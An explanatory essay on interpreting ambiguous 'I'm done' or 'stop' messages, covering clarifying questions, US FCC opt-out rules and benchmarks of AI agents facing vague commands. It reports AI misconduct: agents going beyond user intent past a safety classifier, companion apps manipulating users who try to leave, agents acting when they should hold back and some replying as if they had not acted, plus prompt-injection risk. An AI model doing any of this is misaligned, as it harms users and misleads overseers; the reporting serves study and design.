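All three people answer "yes" to "Are you sure?" because each is confirming what they meant, and the question doesn't show them how the system interpreted the command. The system then removes two of them by mistake. The question also makes the error harder to find, because the system's records now show that both people confirmed.

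A "no" can also mislead the system. Someone who wants to stop for the night might realise the question is about the course and answer "no". The system would probably take this as a wish to continue, and send the next exercise.

"End today's session, or leave the course?" is a better question because people who want different things will answer it differently. But it has no option for someone who has finished the exercise, and that person might just reply "yes". The system could ask "Finished the exercise, stopping for tonight, or leaving the course?" Google's guide to conversation advises asking one question at a time and not overwhelming people with options, so three is probably about the limit for a text message. The system can also use context to shorten the list, for example by dropping the first option if the person has no exercise open.

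The answers should be short, distinct words that have no other meaning in the messaging system. "Cancel" would be a poor choice, because some dental patients who sent it accidentally opted out of all texts. US rules also give certain other words a fixed effect. The answer must come from the user, because text from anywhere else can carry hostile instructions. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found this danger to be much greater when agents stop to ask for clarification.

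Designers can also prevent some ambiguous messages by offering users a way to exit before they ask for one. Oracle's *Conversational Design* suggests including an exit option in every list of choices. If the coaching system asks "Breathing or stretching next?", a person who wants to stop for the night has to write their own reply, which may well be "I'm done". If it asks "Breathing, stretching, or finish for tonight?", they can choose the last option.

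### Naming the consequence

Confirmation is useful when the intended action is clear but the user may not know what it involves. Microsoft's *Confirmations*, a design guide from the Windows 7 era, says confirmations help most when the user faces a relevant and distinct choice that they can't make later.

To settle the meaning, a confirmation question has to name the action and its result. "This cancels your remaining seven weeks. Leave the course?" takes a little longer to read than "Are you sure?", but it gives someone who has only finished an exercise a chance to notice the misunderstanding. The system should also say what will stay the same. In an example from Google, an app asks before it deletes a customer's data and makes clear that it has not cancelled their membership.

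The possible answers can name the action too. Ignore the Code's *Nobody Reads your Dialog Boxes* (2008) recommends labelling buttons with verbs instead of "Yes" and "No", so that people who skip the explanation still see what they are choosing. "Reply LEAVE or STAY" does the same in a text message.

An approval covers only what the user approved, but systems can treat it as covering more. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier, rather than the user, decides whether to allow risky commands. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to go further than the user wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite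 the project's history. Similarly, if a user answers "yes" to the prompt "Finished?", the system shouldn't later count that as agreement to end the course.

For the most destructive actions, the system can require more than a one-word command. Some web services make users type the name of a project before they can delete it. This takes more effort than clicking a button, and it confirms which project they mean as well as whether they want to delete it. Someone who believes they are deleting a test project may notice the mistake when they have to type the name of the live one.

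Making users type a name to confirm a request doesn't help much if the system has misunderstood it, since a trusting user may follow the instructions anyway. It is also a bad way to handle people leaving a program, because stopping a series of texts doesn't justify the extra step, though erasing five weeks of exercise records might.

### Approval by habit

Confirmations only work if people read them, and software designers have long doubted that they do. In *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, Platt says he has never responded to "Are you sure?" by realising his mistake and clicking "No". He thinks people confirm on autopilot because the question appears so often. This is one programmer's opinion, but Anthropic has since published figures that largely support it.

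Claude Code normally asked users to approve commands before running them. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). An earlier Anthropic post reported 93%. A high rate doesn't prove that users weren't reading the requests, since most of the commands were probably safe to approve.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to find out whether people notice a dangerous permission request. While the testers worked on coding tasks, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

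Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the classifier. The testers also had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

Even near the start of a session, people approved five out of six dangerous commands. This early figure is the more worrying one for designers because repetition can't be the only cause, so a system can't solve the problem just by asking rarely.

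Users seem to pay more attention to some questions than others. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for a whole task. People can form an opinion about a plan, while a single command may be hard to judge. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands are dangerous, so the two rejection rates don't show how much of the difference comes from attention.

If people on the coaching course were no more attentive than the testers, a confirmation would prevent few unwanted exits. In the invented table, eight of the 15 people who wrote "I'm done" after a complaint wanted to stay. If the system assumed that all 15 were leaving and asked each to confirm, a rate of 13.6% would mean that about one of the eight noticed the mistake. More would probably notice in practice, because a text about leaving a course is easier to understand than a shell command and arrives much less often. A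 clarifying question has a further advantage because an automatic "yes" does not answer "today's session or the whole course?"

People tired of permission requests also find ways to avoid them. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed altogether. A company that adds confirmations for safety may therefore end up with users who don't see even the important ones.

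### When nobody answers

A system that asks a question needs a *default*, the action it takes if no answer comes. On the coaching course, silence is quite likely, because a person who writes "I'm done" may put the phone away before the question arrives, thinking they have said enough. Google's *Endings* recommends assuming that users are no longer paying attention once they have indicated that the conversation is over.

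After a complaint, pausing is usually the best default, as the earlier comparison of expected harms showed. A good question tells the person what the default is, as in "End today's session, or leave the course? If I don't hear from you, I'll pause your texts and keep your place." The question is longer this way, but the person can ignore it and still know what will happen. The system shouldn't repeat the question the next evening, since that would only add another text.

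The operator also has to decide whether a pause stops the monthly charge. If it stopped only the exercises, the operator would keep collecting money from someone who believes they have left. The operator should either pause the charges too or state clearly in the message that they will continue.

The best default for software depends on who else would notice. If the coding agent asks whether to stop the test server and the user has gone home, it can leave the server running until nobody is connected, and might then shut it down and record how to restart it. When Claude Code runs unattended in auto mode, with nobody there to answer, Anthropic ends the process after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total. That leaves work unfinished, but the agent doesn't treat a person's absence as permission.

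### The case against asking

Google's *Endings* page recommends letting people leave without questioning them, unless they would lose significant progress. People stop for many reasons, including interruptions, boredom and frustration with an app that has misunderstood them. The page says that the user should decide when the conversation ends, and that designers should trust that people meant what they asked for.

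The page is undated, but Google wrote it for developers of Conversational Actions, which were custom voice apps for Google Assistant. Google introduced them in 2016, according to Android Central's *Google to sunset Assistant's Conversational Actions*, and closed the platform on 13 June 2023, as Google's *Conversational Actions sunset overview* had announced. The advice therefore predates today's AI agents.

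The reasoning still applies to many products. Someone who left one of those voice apps by mistake could open it again, so they lost only a few seconds to a wrong guess. Asking every time would have taken more time across all users. The exception for significant progress shows that Google was considering the same tradeoff as in the decision rule for asking. For the coaching course, the advice is right when a person is only stopping for the night.

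Microsoft's *End conversations gracefully* says that the most accurate way for a system to know whether a conversation is over is to ask, and suggests questions such as "Can I help with anything else?" This advice applies after the system has completed a request, when the user hasn't yet said that they are finished, while Google's advice covers users who have just said so. A system could follow both by asking "Anything else tonight?" after an exercise and accepting "I'm done" as the answer.

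Judging by Anthropic's figures, frequent questions also make later ones less effective. If an operator has the system ask about every "I'm done", people may be replying without reading by the time it asks about ending the course.

### When a question keeps people from leaving

A company that earns money from keeping users has another reason to ask questions when they try to leave. Some companion apps, which offer conversations with an artificial friend or partner, already respond to goodbyes in ways that make leaving harder. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six such apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges before the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now".

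Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies contained at least one manipulative tactic. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation. It produced no manipulative replies, so companions built with language models don't inevitably behave this way.

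The most common tactic, in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). About a fifth pressured the user to answer a question. Others claimed that the app would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described the character physically holding on to the user. A few ignored the goodbye.

Simulated users can't show whether these replies work, so De Freitas and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,161 people. Each talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye, and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The table gives averages for what they did after the reply.

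| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Extra messages | Extra seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| Claims to need the user | 0.93 | 42 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Refuses to let the user go | 1.59 | 63 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |

The hint at one more thing kept people talking mainly out of curiosity, and other replies made them angry enough to argue. They didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite to the chatbot even when its replies were rude.

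A clarifying question on the coaching course could exploit the same politeness. "Before you go, was it something about the exercises?" sounds considerate, but many people would feel obliged to answer, and neither yes nor no helps the system decide what to end. "End today's session, or leave the course?" does help, as long as one reply is enough and the texts stop if the person chooses to leave. The question becomes an obstacle if the operator responds to "leave the course" by asking for a reason, then offering a discount, then asking "Are you sure?"

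Operators can't rely on complaints to detect this. De Freitas and colleagues asked another 1,137 people to imagine getting one of the replies from an app. Those who saw the hint at one more thing rated their intention to quit the app at 43 on a 100-point scale, compared with 46 for a neutral farewell, a difference that could easily be chance. They recognised the reply as more manipulative than the neutral one but didn't seem to hold it against the company. The tactic that kept people longest was therefore also one of the least likely to drive them away. Operators could learn more by counting the messages people have to send between first asking to leave and receiving the last reply.

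Legitimate safeguards can serve the same purpose. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research on services that made users verify an account deletion by email or allowed it only from a desktop computer. Such steps can prevent accidental or malicious deletion, but they can also make people give up on deleting the account, and the company benefits in both cases.

### When "I'm done" may mean distress

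None of the questions so far suits a person who writes "I'm done" in distress, so the system has to consider that possibility before choosing between the other meanings.

The words alone rarely show what the person means, so the system should check what came before. Relevant signs include recent messages about hopelessness or self-harm, a sudden change in how the person writes, and an exercise that asked about something painful. "I'm done" one minute after "Finished exercise 3?" probably means the person has finished the exercise, but the system should read it differently if they wrote "nothing helps any more" earlier that afternoon.

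Developers of general chatbots have had trouble with this kind of connection between messages. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards worked in short conversations but could become less reliable in long ones, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, the company later estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced responses that fell short of its standards in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. It cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare.

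OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) discusses messages that seem ordinary by themselves but mean something else after earlier signs of distress. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to notice such signs within a conversation. For signs in separate conversations, it added "safety summaries", short factual notes that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when they are relevant to a serious risk.

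In OpenAI's tests on suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across several conversations. OpenAI designed the tests around difficult cases and didn't publish the rates before and after, so the figures don't show how often ChatGPT still fails to respond safely. The safety summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some contained mistakes. A wrong note about a person's mental state could distort how the system interprets their messages for as long as it keeps the note.

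A coaching system could store something similar, such as "said on Tuesday that nothing helps", without keeping the whole conversation. Even so, most of its alarms would be false. Suppose one "I'm done" in 1,000 comes from a person in distress, and the system catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 messages, it would flag nine from people in distress and about 500 from people who were fine, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

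Because so many alarms are false, the first reply should be harmless to someone who has only finished an exercise. In the United States, for example, the system could write "No more exercises tonight. If things feel like too much right now, you can call or text 988 at any time." 988 is the national crisis line, and a course with members in other countries needs the right number for each. A trained person can then read the flagged conversations and decide who needs a personal reply. If the earlier messages point clearly to danger, the system should bring in the trained person immediately, without waiting for the user's answer.

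The operator should get the wording from clinicians, as OpenAI says it did when it consulted more than 170 mental health experts. It should also keep this check separate from the decision about leaving, so that someone who asks to quit the course doesn't first have to convince the system that they are all right. The message that ends the texts can include the crisis line.

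## How US law settled the scope of "stop"

US law limits how operators can interpret "stop" or "I'm done". Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, a company generally needs a person's consent before sending them automated calls or texts, and the person can withdraw that consent. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes the rules on how people withdraw consent and which messages must then end.

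A bank may send the same customer payment reminders, fraud alerts and login codes. If the customer replies "STOP" to a payment reminder, the request could cover only the reminders or everything the bank sends, including fraud alerts. In 2024 the FCC decided that the request should cover everything. It postponed that requirement twice, then replaced it in September 2026 before anyone had to comply.

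### Seven reserved words

The FCC's *Strengthening the Ability of Consumers To Stop Robocalls* (2024) lists seven replies to a text that always count as withdrawing consent: "stop", "quit", "end", "revoke", "opt out", "cancel" and "unsubscribe". The FCC chose them because people and companies already used them to express a clear wish to leave, and because software can recognise them automatically.

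These words are clear when the texts are the only thing a person could be ending. But on the coaching course, a person asked "End today's session, or leave the course?" may reply "End", which is on the list. The operator could argue that the person was answering a question about tonight, not withdrawing consent, but the messaging provider's software may well have blocked the number by then. Asking the person to reply "TONIGHT" or "LEAVE" avoids the problem.

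People can also withdraw consent using other words. The sender must honour a reply if a reasonable person would understand it as a request to withdraw consent. "Don't text me anymore" would surely pass that test, while "I'm done" would pass only in some situations. If the two sides disagree, the FCC or a court looks at the totality of the circumstances, including whether the person could reasonably expect the request to get through and whether the sender could have acted on it without undue burden. The sender must explain why the reply should not count.

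The sender must act within a reasonable time, and within ten business days at most. The FCC had proposed 24 hours but accepted that many companies, especially small ones, could not meet that deadline. In ten business days, or two weeks, a course that texts every evening could send up to 14 more exercises, a sixth of the program. But an operator whose software removes people within seconds would struggle to show that a two-week delay was reasonable.

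### One clarifying text

A sender that gets a "stop" may reply once to confirm it. In 2024 the FCC also allowed that reply to include a clarifying question, after the bank Capital One asked for permission to find out which messages a customer wanted to end. The permission came with five conditions:

- The person must have agreed to receive several categories of message from the sender.
- The sender may ask only once. If the person answers with another "stop", the sender may not ask again.
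- If the text goes out within five minutes, the law presumes that the person's earlier consent covers it. If it goes out later, the sender has to show that the delay was reasonable.
- The text may not contain advertising or try to change the person's mind.
- If the person doesn't answer, the sender must end every automated call and text that requires consent.

The last condition came from consumer groups, which supported Capital One's request only if not replying counted as opting out of all messages. It gives the sender a strong reason to write a clear question, because customers who are confused and don't reply will get no more messages. It also means that people who are tired of texts don't have to send another one to stop them.

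The same default would work badly for most "I'm done" messages, because few people who send them want to leave. Someone who replies "STOP" has asked for something to end, so only the scope is in doubt.

### Why the FCC gave up "revoke all"

The requirement that one opt-out end everything became known as "revoke all". It applied across channels, so a person who replied "STOP" to a text would also stop getting automated voice calls. The FCC reasoned that people consent to be contacted at a particular number, and that by withdrawing consent they are asking the caller to stop contacting them there.

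An exception for messages that don't require consent made the effect of "STOP" harder to predict. Banks, for example, may send certain fraud alerts without consent, within limits on number and frequency. A customer who replied "STOP" to an advertisement would still get those alerts, but replying "STOP" to an alert would end both the alerts and the advertisements.

"Revoke all" was due to take effect on 11 April 2025. Four days earlier, after a request from associations of banks and other financial institutions, the FCC delayed it by a year. The FCC (2026) described this delay when it announced a second one, until 31 January 2027.

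The commissioners unanimously approved the replacement, an order known as FCC 26-67, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 25 November. When someone opts out in reply to an informational message, meaning one with no advertising or telemarketing, the sender may now limit the opt-out to that category of message. An opt-out in reply to a marketing message ends all marketing from that sender.

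The FCC's reason was that "revoke all" often went further than people intended. In the order, it called the old requirement "overinclusive", according to a law firm's summary, Kelley Drye's *FCC Revises TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2026). In a draft released three weeks before the vote, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), the FCC pointed out that someone who opts out of payment reminders could also lose fraud alerts, login codes, appointment reminders and notices of power cuts, perhaps without realising it. The final order largely follows that draft, according to National Law Review's *FCC Adopts TCPA Opt-Out Changes for Retailers and Consumer Brands* (2026).

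The evidence about what people intend is thin. The draft cites a survey submitted by the American Bankers Association, in which 62% of respondents were concerned that the rule would make their bank stop sending all messages, including fraud alerts. This shows that people dislike the idea of losing fraud alerts when asked about it, but not what they meant the last time they texted "STOP". To find that out, a sender would have to ask people soon after they opted out, and the draft mentions no such study. Many of the companies that commented also had a financial interest, because applying one opt-out across separate systems is expensive.

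Still, consumer groups agreed that the rule was too broad, and no commenter opposed changing it. It also makes sense to treat marketing differently. A wide reading of "STOP" is safe for a shop's advertisements because someone who stops them by accident loses very little, while someone who accidentally stops fraud alerts could lose a lot of money. The FCC gave a more legalistic reason, which is that marketing is a single category with no exemption from the consent requirement.

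The new rule makes it more likely that people who want all messages to stop will keep getting some. A person who gets five categories of informational text may have to opt out five times. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, had therefore supported the change on the condition that senders state clearly that an opt-out covers only one type of message and offer an automated way to stop all of them. The FCC narrowed the rule without requiring either. The draft describes the burden of making more than one request as "minimal". The FCC did ask for further comment on a one-step way to stop everything, including whether people might use it by accident and lose messages they want. One industry commenter argued that the act doesn't require such an option and that it would be a significant burden.

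Senders also have some freedom to decide how many categories they have. National Law Review's *FCC Narrows the TCPA “Revoke All” Rule, Permits Exclusive Opt-Out Methods* (2026) points out that the order gives examples of categories but doesn't define the term. The coaching operator could treat exercises, evening reminders, progress reports and weekly tips as four categories, although most people would probably think of them all as "the course". The article warns that internal labels will provide little protection if the messages' content doesn't support the distinction.

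### When the sender chooses the word

The order also reverses the FCC's position on how people may opt out. In 2024 the agency prohibited senders from insisting on one method, because that could make opting out significantly harder. Senders may now designate one or more of three methods as the only ways to opt out: a voice or keypress option during a call, a reply containing one of the seven words, or a website or phone number. They must disclose the method clearly in every message and can then disregard requests made in any other way.

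A text sender that uses reply words for opt-outs doesn't have to print all seven. According to National Law Review's *FCC Adopts Overhaul of TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2026), "Reply STOP to opt out" is enough, as long as the system also accepts the other six.

Even before the order, courts sometimes rejected opt-outs that didn't follow the sender's instructions. In *Rando v. Edible Arrangements* (2018), a customer of a fruit-basket company had answered its texts with requests such as "Take my contact info off please", although the texts gave "STOP" as the way to opt out. A federal court in New Jersey dismissed the claim because the customer had not used a reasonable method. The same year, in *Epps v. Earth Fare*, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a similar case against a grocery chain. The plaintiff had written polite full sentences asking the chain to stop texting, and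 the trial judge had noted that following the instruction would have been no more trouble.

Both customers' wishes were clear, but the courts asked whether the method they used was reasonable, and gave weight to how easy the advertised method was. Both customers would probably have had a better case under the 2024 reasonable-person test, because it concerns what the words convey. Under the new order, a company that designates "STOP" can expect the 2018 result without arguing about what was reasonable.

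Companies had asked for this certainty. Banks told the FCC that building systems to recognise every possible wording was expensive, and other senders complained that staff had to process such requests by hand. One industry commenter accused some plaintiffs of deliberately using ambiguous phrases so that the software would miss them and the plaintiffs could sue. Consumer groups accepted exclusive methods provided they were easy, automated and clearly disclosed. The FCC refused to let debt collectors use a method from their own regulations that requires people to write in.

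But people don't always follow instructions, even clear ones. Some people who left the Australian text service for breast cancer survivors used their own words to opt out. A US service that had designated "STOP" as the only way to opt out could lawfully keep texting people like them, even though a language model or any member of staff could understand the request.

### What "I'm done" achieves

Suppose these rules apply to the coaching course and the operator has not designated an exclusive method. "I'm done" isn't one of the seven expressions, so it counts only if a reasonable person would understand it as withdrawing consent. The table shows how the result depends on the text the person is answering. The "2024 rule" column shows what would have happened if the "revoke all" requirement had taken effect.

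| The text that "I'm done" answers | Does it count? | What must end if it counts, 2024 rule | What must end if it counts, 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Finished exercise 3?" | Almost certainly not | Every text that requires consent | Exercise texts |
| A reminder, after the person has complained about reminders | Arguable | Every text that requires consent | Reminders |
| An offer to upgrade to a more expensive course | Arguable | Every text that requires consent | All marketing |

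Nearly half of the invented senders who had just complained wanted to leave, so a court could reasonably decide such a case either way. An operator can't make that judgment if its classifier receives only the message. The operator could treat every "I'm done" as a withdrawal and remove dozens of people who have only finished an exercise, or treat none of them that way and risk breaking the law.

The category also depends on the content of the operator's text. An exercise that ends with "Upgrade now for more like this" contains an advertisement, so an opt-out in reply would probably count as an opt-out from marketing. The operator might then conclude that it could keep sending ordinary exercises, even if the person was tired of the exercises themselves.

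If the operator has designated "STOP" and includes it in every text, "I'm done" has no legal effect under the new FCC rule, whatever came before it. The person has to send one of the seven words. Even then, the operator may still send other categories of informational text.

These rules don't determine whether the person has left the course, because they govern messages and a subscription is a separate agreement. A person who replies "STOP" to a payment reminder may stop getting the reminders while the payments continue. The operator would have obeyed the rule, but the person might not find out for months that they were still paying.

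#### May the operator still ask?

It is less clear whether a sender may still use its confirmation text to ask what the person meant. The September draft deletes the sentence that allowed this and keeps only the permission to confirm the opt-out. In the notice accompanying the final order, the FCC asks for comment on whether confirmation texts may ask which category the person intended to stop, according to two National Law Review articles. The FCC would have little reason to ask if the rule still allowed it, so the permission has probably gone. Operators should check the final wording in the *Federal Register* of 26 October 2026 before relying on that.

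If the permission has gone, an operator without an exclusive method would need to know what "I'm done" meant before it could tell whether it was allowed to ask. If the user did not withdraw consent, the operator can send any question, because it still has permission to text, but if the user did, it may not be allowed to send even one.

Designating an exclusive method removes this difficulty. "I'm done" then leaves the person's consent in place, so the operator can safely ask "Stopping for tonight? Reply TONIGHT. To end all course texts, reply STOP." An operator that cares about its users will ask, but the FCC rule also allows it to ignore the message and send exercise 4.

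The FCC is also reconsidering how to treat people who don't answer a clarifying text. The American Bankers Association, the National Consumer Law Center and ACA International, which represents debt collectors, jointly proposed methods that would in effect opt them out of everything. The Edison Electric Institute, a trade group for power companies, objected that this was too broad and might not reflect what customers wanted. Comments are due by 25 November 2026 and replies to them by 28 December.

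#### Other rules that may apply

State law and industry standards can give "I'm done" more effect than the FCC does. National Law Review (2026) notes that many contracts for text-messaging services incorporate guidelines from the wireless industry group CTIA, which call on senders to honour opt-outs in plain language as well as standard keywords. In Virginia, companies must honour a reply of "STOP" or "UNSUBSCRIBE" to a sales text for at least ten years. So even if the FCC's order lets a company disregard "STOP" because it designated only a website for opt-outs, the company may still have to act on text replies.

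However, the FCC's rules may not cover the coaching course. They apply mainly to texts sent with an "automatic telephone dialing system", a term the Supreme Court interpreted narrowly in 2021. A service that texts only its own subscribers, from a stored list, may well fall outside that definition. Some courts have also limited the FCC's authority under the act, according to National Law Review's *How Will the FCC’s New TCPA Rules Change Call and Text Opt-Outs?* (2026). Law360's *7th Circ. Says TCPA Do-Not-Call Rule Doesn't Cover Texts* reports that a federal appeals court has ruled that the act's separate do-not-call restrictions don't apply to text messages. An operator would be unwise to base its whole exit process on the current legal minimum.

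### Stop, ask or carry on

US courts have faced a similar problem when suspects in police custody make unclear requests for a lawyer. Police must stop questioning a suspect who asks for one, but frightened people often hedge. By the early 1990s, courts had taken three approaches:

- **Stop at once.** Any mention of a lawyer, however vague, ends the questioning.
- **Ask.** The police may ask what the suspect meant, but nothing else until they know.
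- **Carry on.** The police may continue until the suspect makes a clear request.

The Supreme Court chose between them in *Davis v. United States* (1994). Navy investigators were questioning a sailor, Robert Davis, about a killing. About an hour and a half into the interview, he said, "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer." They asked whether he was requesting one, and he said no. The interview continued for about another hour, until he said he wanted a lawyer before saying anything else. The prosecution later used statements he had made between those two remarks.

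All nine justices agreed that it could, because the investigators had asked and Davis had answered. They disagreed about whether the investigators had needed to ask, and a majority of five held that they had not. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that police need a rule they can apply without guessing, and that stopping at every vague remark would obstruct investigations even when the suspect didn't want a lawyer. She acknowledged that the rule would disadvantage some suspects who were afraid or had trouble expressing themselves, but thought the warnings police give before questioning protected these suspects well enough. She also called clarifying questions often good practice.

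Justice David Souter and three others would have required those questions. He argued that people in custody often speak indirectly because they feel powerless. If the police ignore a suspect who believes he has asked for a lawyer, the suspect may conclude that asking again is useless.

The FCC's exclusive methods resemble the majority's approach because the sender may continue until the person uses an approved word, and "Reply STOP to opt out" serves the same purpose as the warning. The 2024 clarifying text was closer to Souter's view, with the added protection that the sender had to stop everything if the person didn't reply.

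Some of the majority's reasoning applies to text messages. Treating every "I'm done" as a request to leave the coaching course would remove many people who had only finished an exercise, just as ending an interview at every unclear mention of a lawyer would cut off suspects who didn't want one. A fixed word also spares the operator from guessing. But the majority weighed a suspect's protection against the public's interest in solving crimes, and an operator has no comparable reason to keep sending exercises to someone who may have asked it to stop. Souter's concern applies more directly. Someone who writes "I'm done", thinks they have left, and gets exercise 4 the next evening may reasonably decide that nobody is reading their replies, and block the number instead of looking for the right word.

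## How AI agents handle vague commands

The operator of a text service can decide in advance what "STOP" will do, but the developer of a general-purpose AI agent can't do this for every command. People ask agents to tidy folders, fix software, move money and change bookings, and they phrase these requests in their own words. The agent therefore has to decide during the task whether it has enough information to go ahead.

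An agent can mishandle a vague command in three ways. It may not notice that the command is ambiguous, it may notice but carry on without asking, or it may ask about the wrong thing or in a way that the user can't answer. The first two failures look the same to the user, who gets no question in either case, but the first requires the agent to get better at detecting ambiguity, while the second only requires it to ask.

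### Acting when they should hold back

The benchmark by Liu and colleagues, which includes the cancelled flight described earlier, covers the widest range of situations. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the data. In one task, the agent should do what the user asked. In the other, the change makes that a mistake, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score 0%. An agent that chooses at random would average at most 25%.

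The table gives percentage scores for the best model from each of three companies and the average for all 17 models tested. It shows three of the eight kinds of problem and the overall result.

| Model | Missing detail | Ambiguous action | High-stakes action | All eight kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 33 | 53 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55 | 50 | 48 | 59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61 | 33 | 43 | 53 |
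| Average of 17 models | 51 | 39 | 36 | 46 |

Each kind of problem has only 30 to 39 pairs, so small differences between models mean little. But on average, agents scored clearly lower on ambiguous and high-stakes actions than on missing details. The open-weight model GLM-5 had the best score on ambiguous actions, at 53%.

Most of the errors came from acting too readily. On average, the agents carried out 81% of the tasks they should have done, but held back on only 59% of those they shouldn't have. Liu and colleagues also looked at only the pairs in which a model could do the permitted task. In those pairs, the median model still wrongly went ahead with the task it shouldn't have done, or failed to object clearly, 41% of the time.

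The agents also took little account of what their actions would do. They refused or asked for clarification in 63% of the tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 62% of those that only required a report. Under the expected-cost rule, an agent should ask more readily when a mistake would be hard to undo.

In about 18% of the runs in this test where an agent should have held back, it took no critical action but never clearly told the user that it was stopping or needed more information. In about 20%, it acted anyway. In another 2.6%, it acted and then replied as if it had held back. This last failure is especially harmful because a user who believes that nothing has happened won't try to undo the action. GPT-5.1 did this in about 10% of the runs in which it should have refrained from changing something.

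*Drift-Bench* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took 350 tasks that agents could normally complete and rewrote each request to give it an unclear goal, a false assumption, a missing or distorted detail, or ambiguous wording. In tasks involving an operating system or a database, it measured how often the agent used a risky tool before asking a useful question or refusing. This happened about 70% of the time when the request contained a false assumption or lacked a detail, and about 40% when the goal was unclear.

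### Not noticing

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can tell a complete request from an incomplete one. The study used 500 real software issues, which are descriptions of bugs to fix or changes to make. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a short version of each that left out most of the detail, particularly code snippets and error messages. Each agent then got either the original or the short version, and could ask questions. A good agent would ask about the short issues and start work on the complete ones without asking.

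The table shows how often five of the six models made each error, in percent. "Missed" means the agent got a short issue and didn't ask about it. "Needless" means it asked about a complete one.

| Model | Missed, told it may ask | Needless, told it may ask | Missed, told asking is critical | Needless, told asking is critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 8 | 18 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 | 0 | 10 | 36 |
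| DeepSeek-V2 | 31 | 30 | 94 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 | 46 | 6 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Stronger encouragement reduced both errors only for Claude Sonnet 4. Llama went from asking about roughly half the issues to nearly all of them, whether or not they were complete. DeepSeek asked less often when told that asking was critical, and Qwen never asked. When the instructions didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any.

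The short issues were vaguer than most incomplete issues that people write, which tend to include some code or an error message, so the gaps should have been easier to spot. The researchers counted only questions asked in the first three turns and would have missed any asked later, but they report that models that don't ask early rarely recover.

Some gaps only become visible once the work has begun. *HIL-BENCH* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each built around three to five such gaps. One request asks for the number of "quick pit stops", but neither the database nor its documentation defines how short a stop has to be to count as quick. Other requests have several reasonable interpretations or contradict themselves.

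The agent could ask a simulated human about any gap. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 63% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had only the written request. An agent that asks all its questions before it starts will therefore miss most gaps of this kind.

The next table compares how the models did when they had all the information and when they had to ask for what was missing. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Gaps found" is the share of missing details that the model asked about.

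| Model | Type of task | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Database | 87% | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Database | 86% | 17% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 34% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Programming | 72% | 3% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Programming | 64% | 2% | 31% |
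| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programming | 88% | 7% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 69% | 12% | 36% |

The fall in pass rates makes the models look worse at spotting gaps than they were, because missing even one gap was enough to fail a task. An agent with a 62% chance of finding each of four gaps, independently of the others, would find all four in about 15% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would have about a 38% chance of finding all four in at least one of them. The share of gaps found is therefore a better guide to how often an agent would ask about a single ambiguous command.

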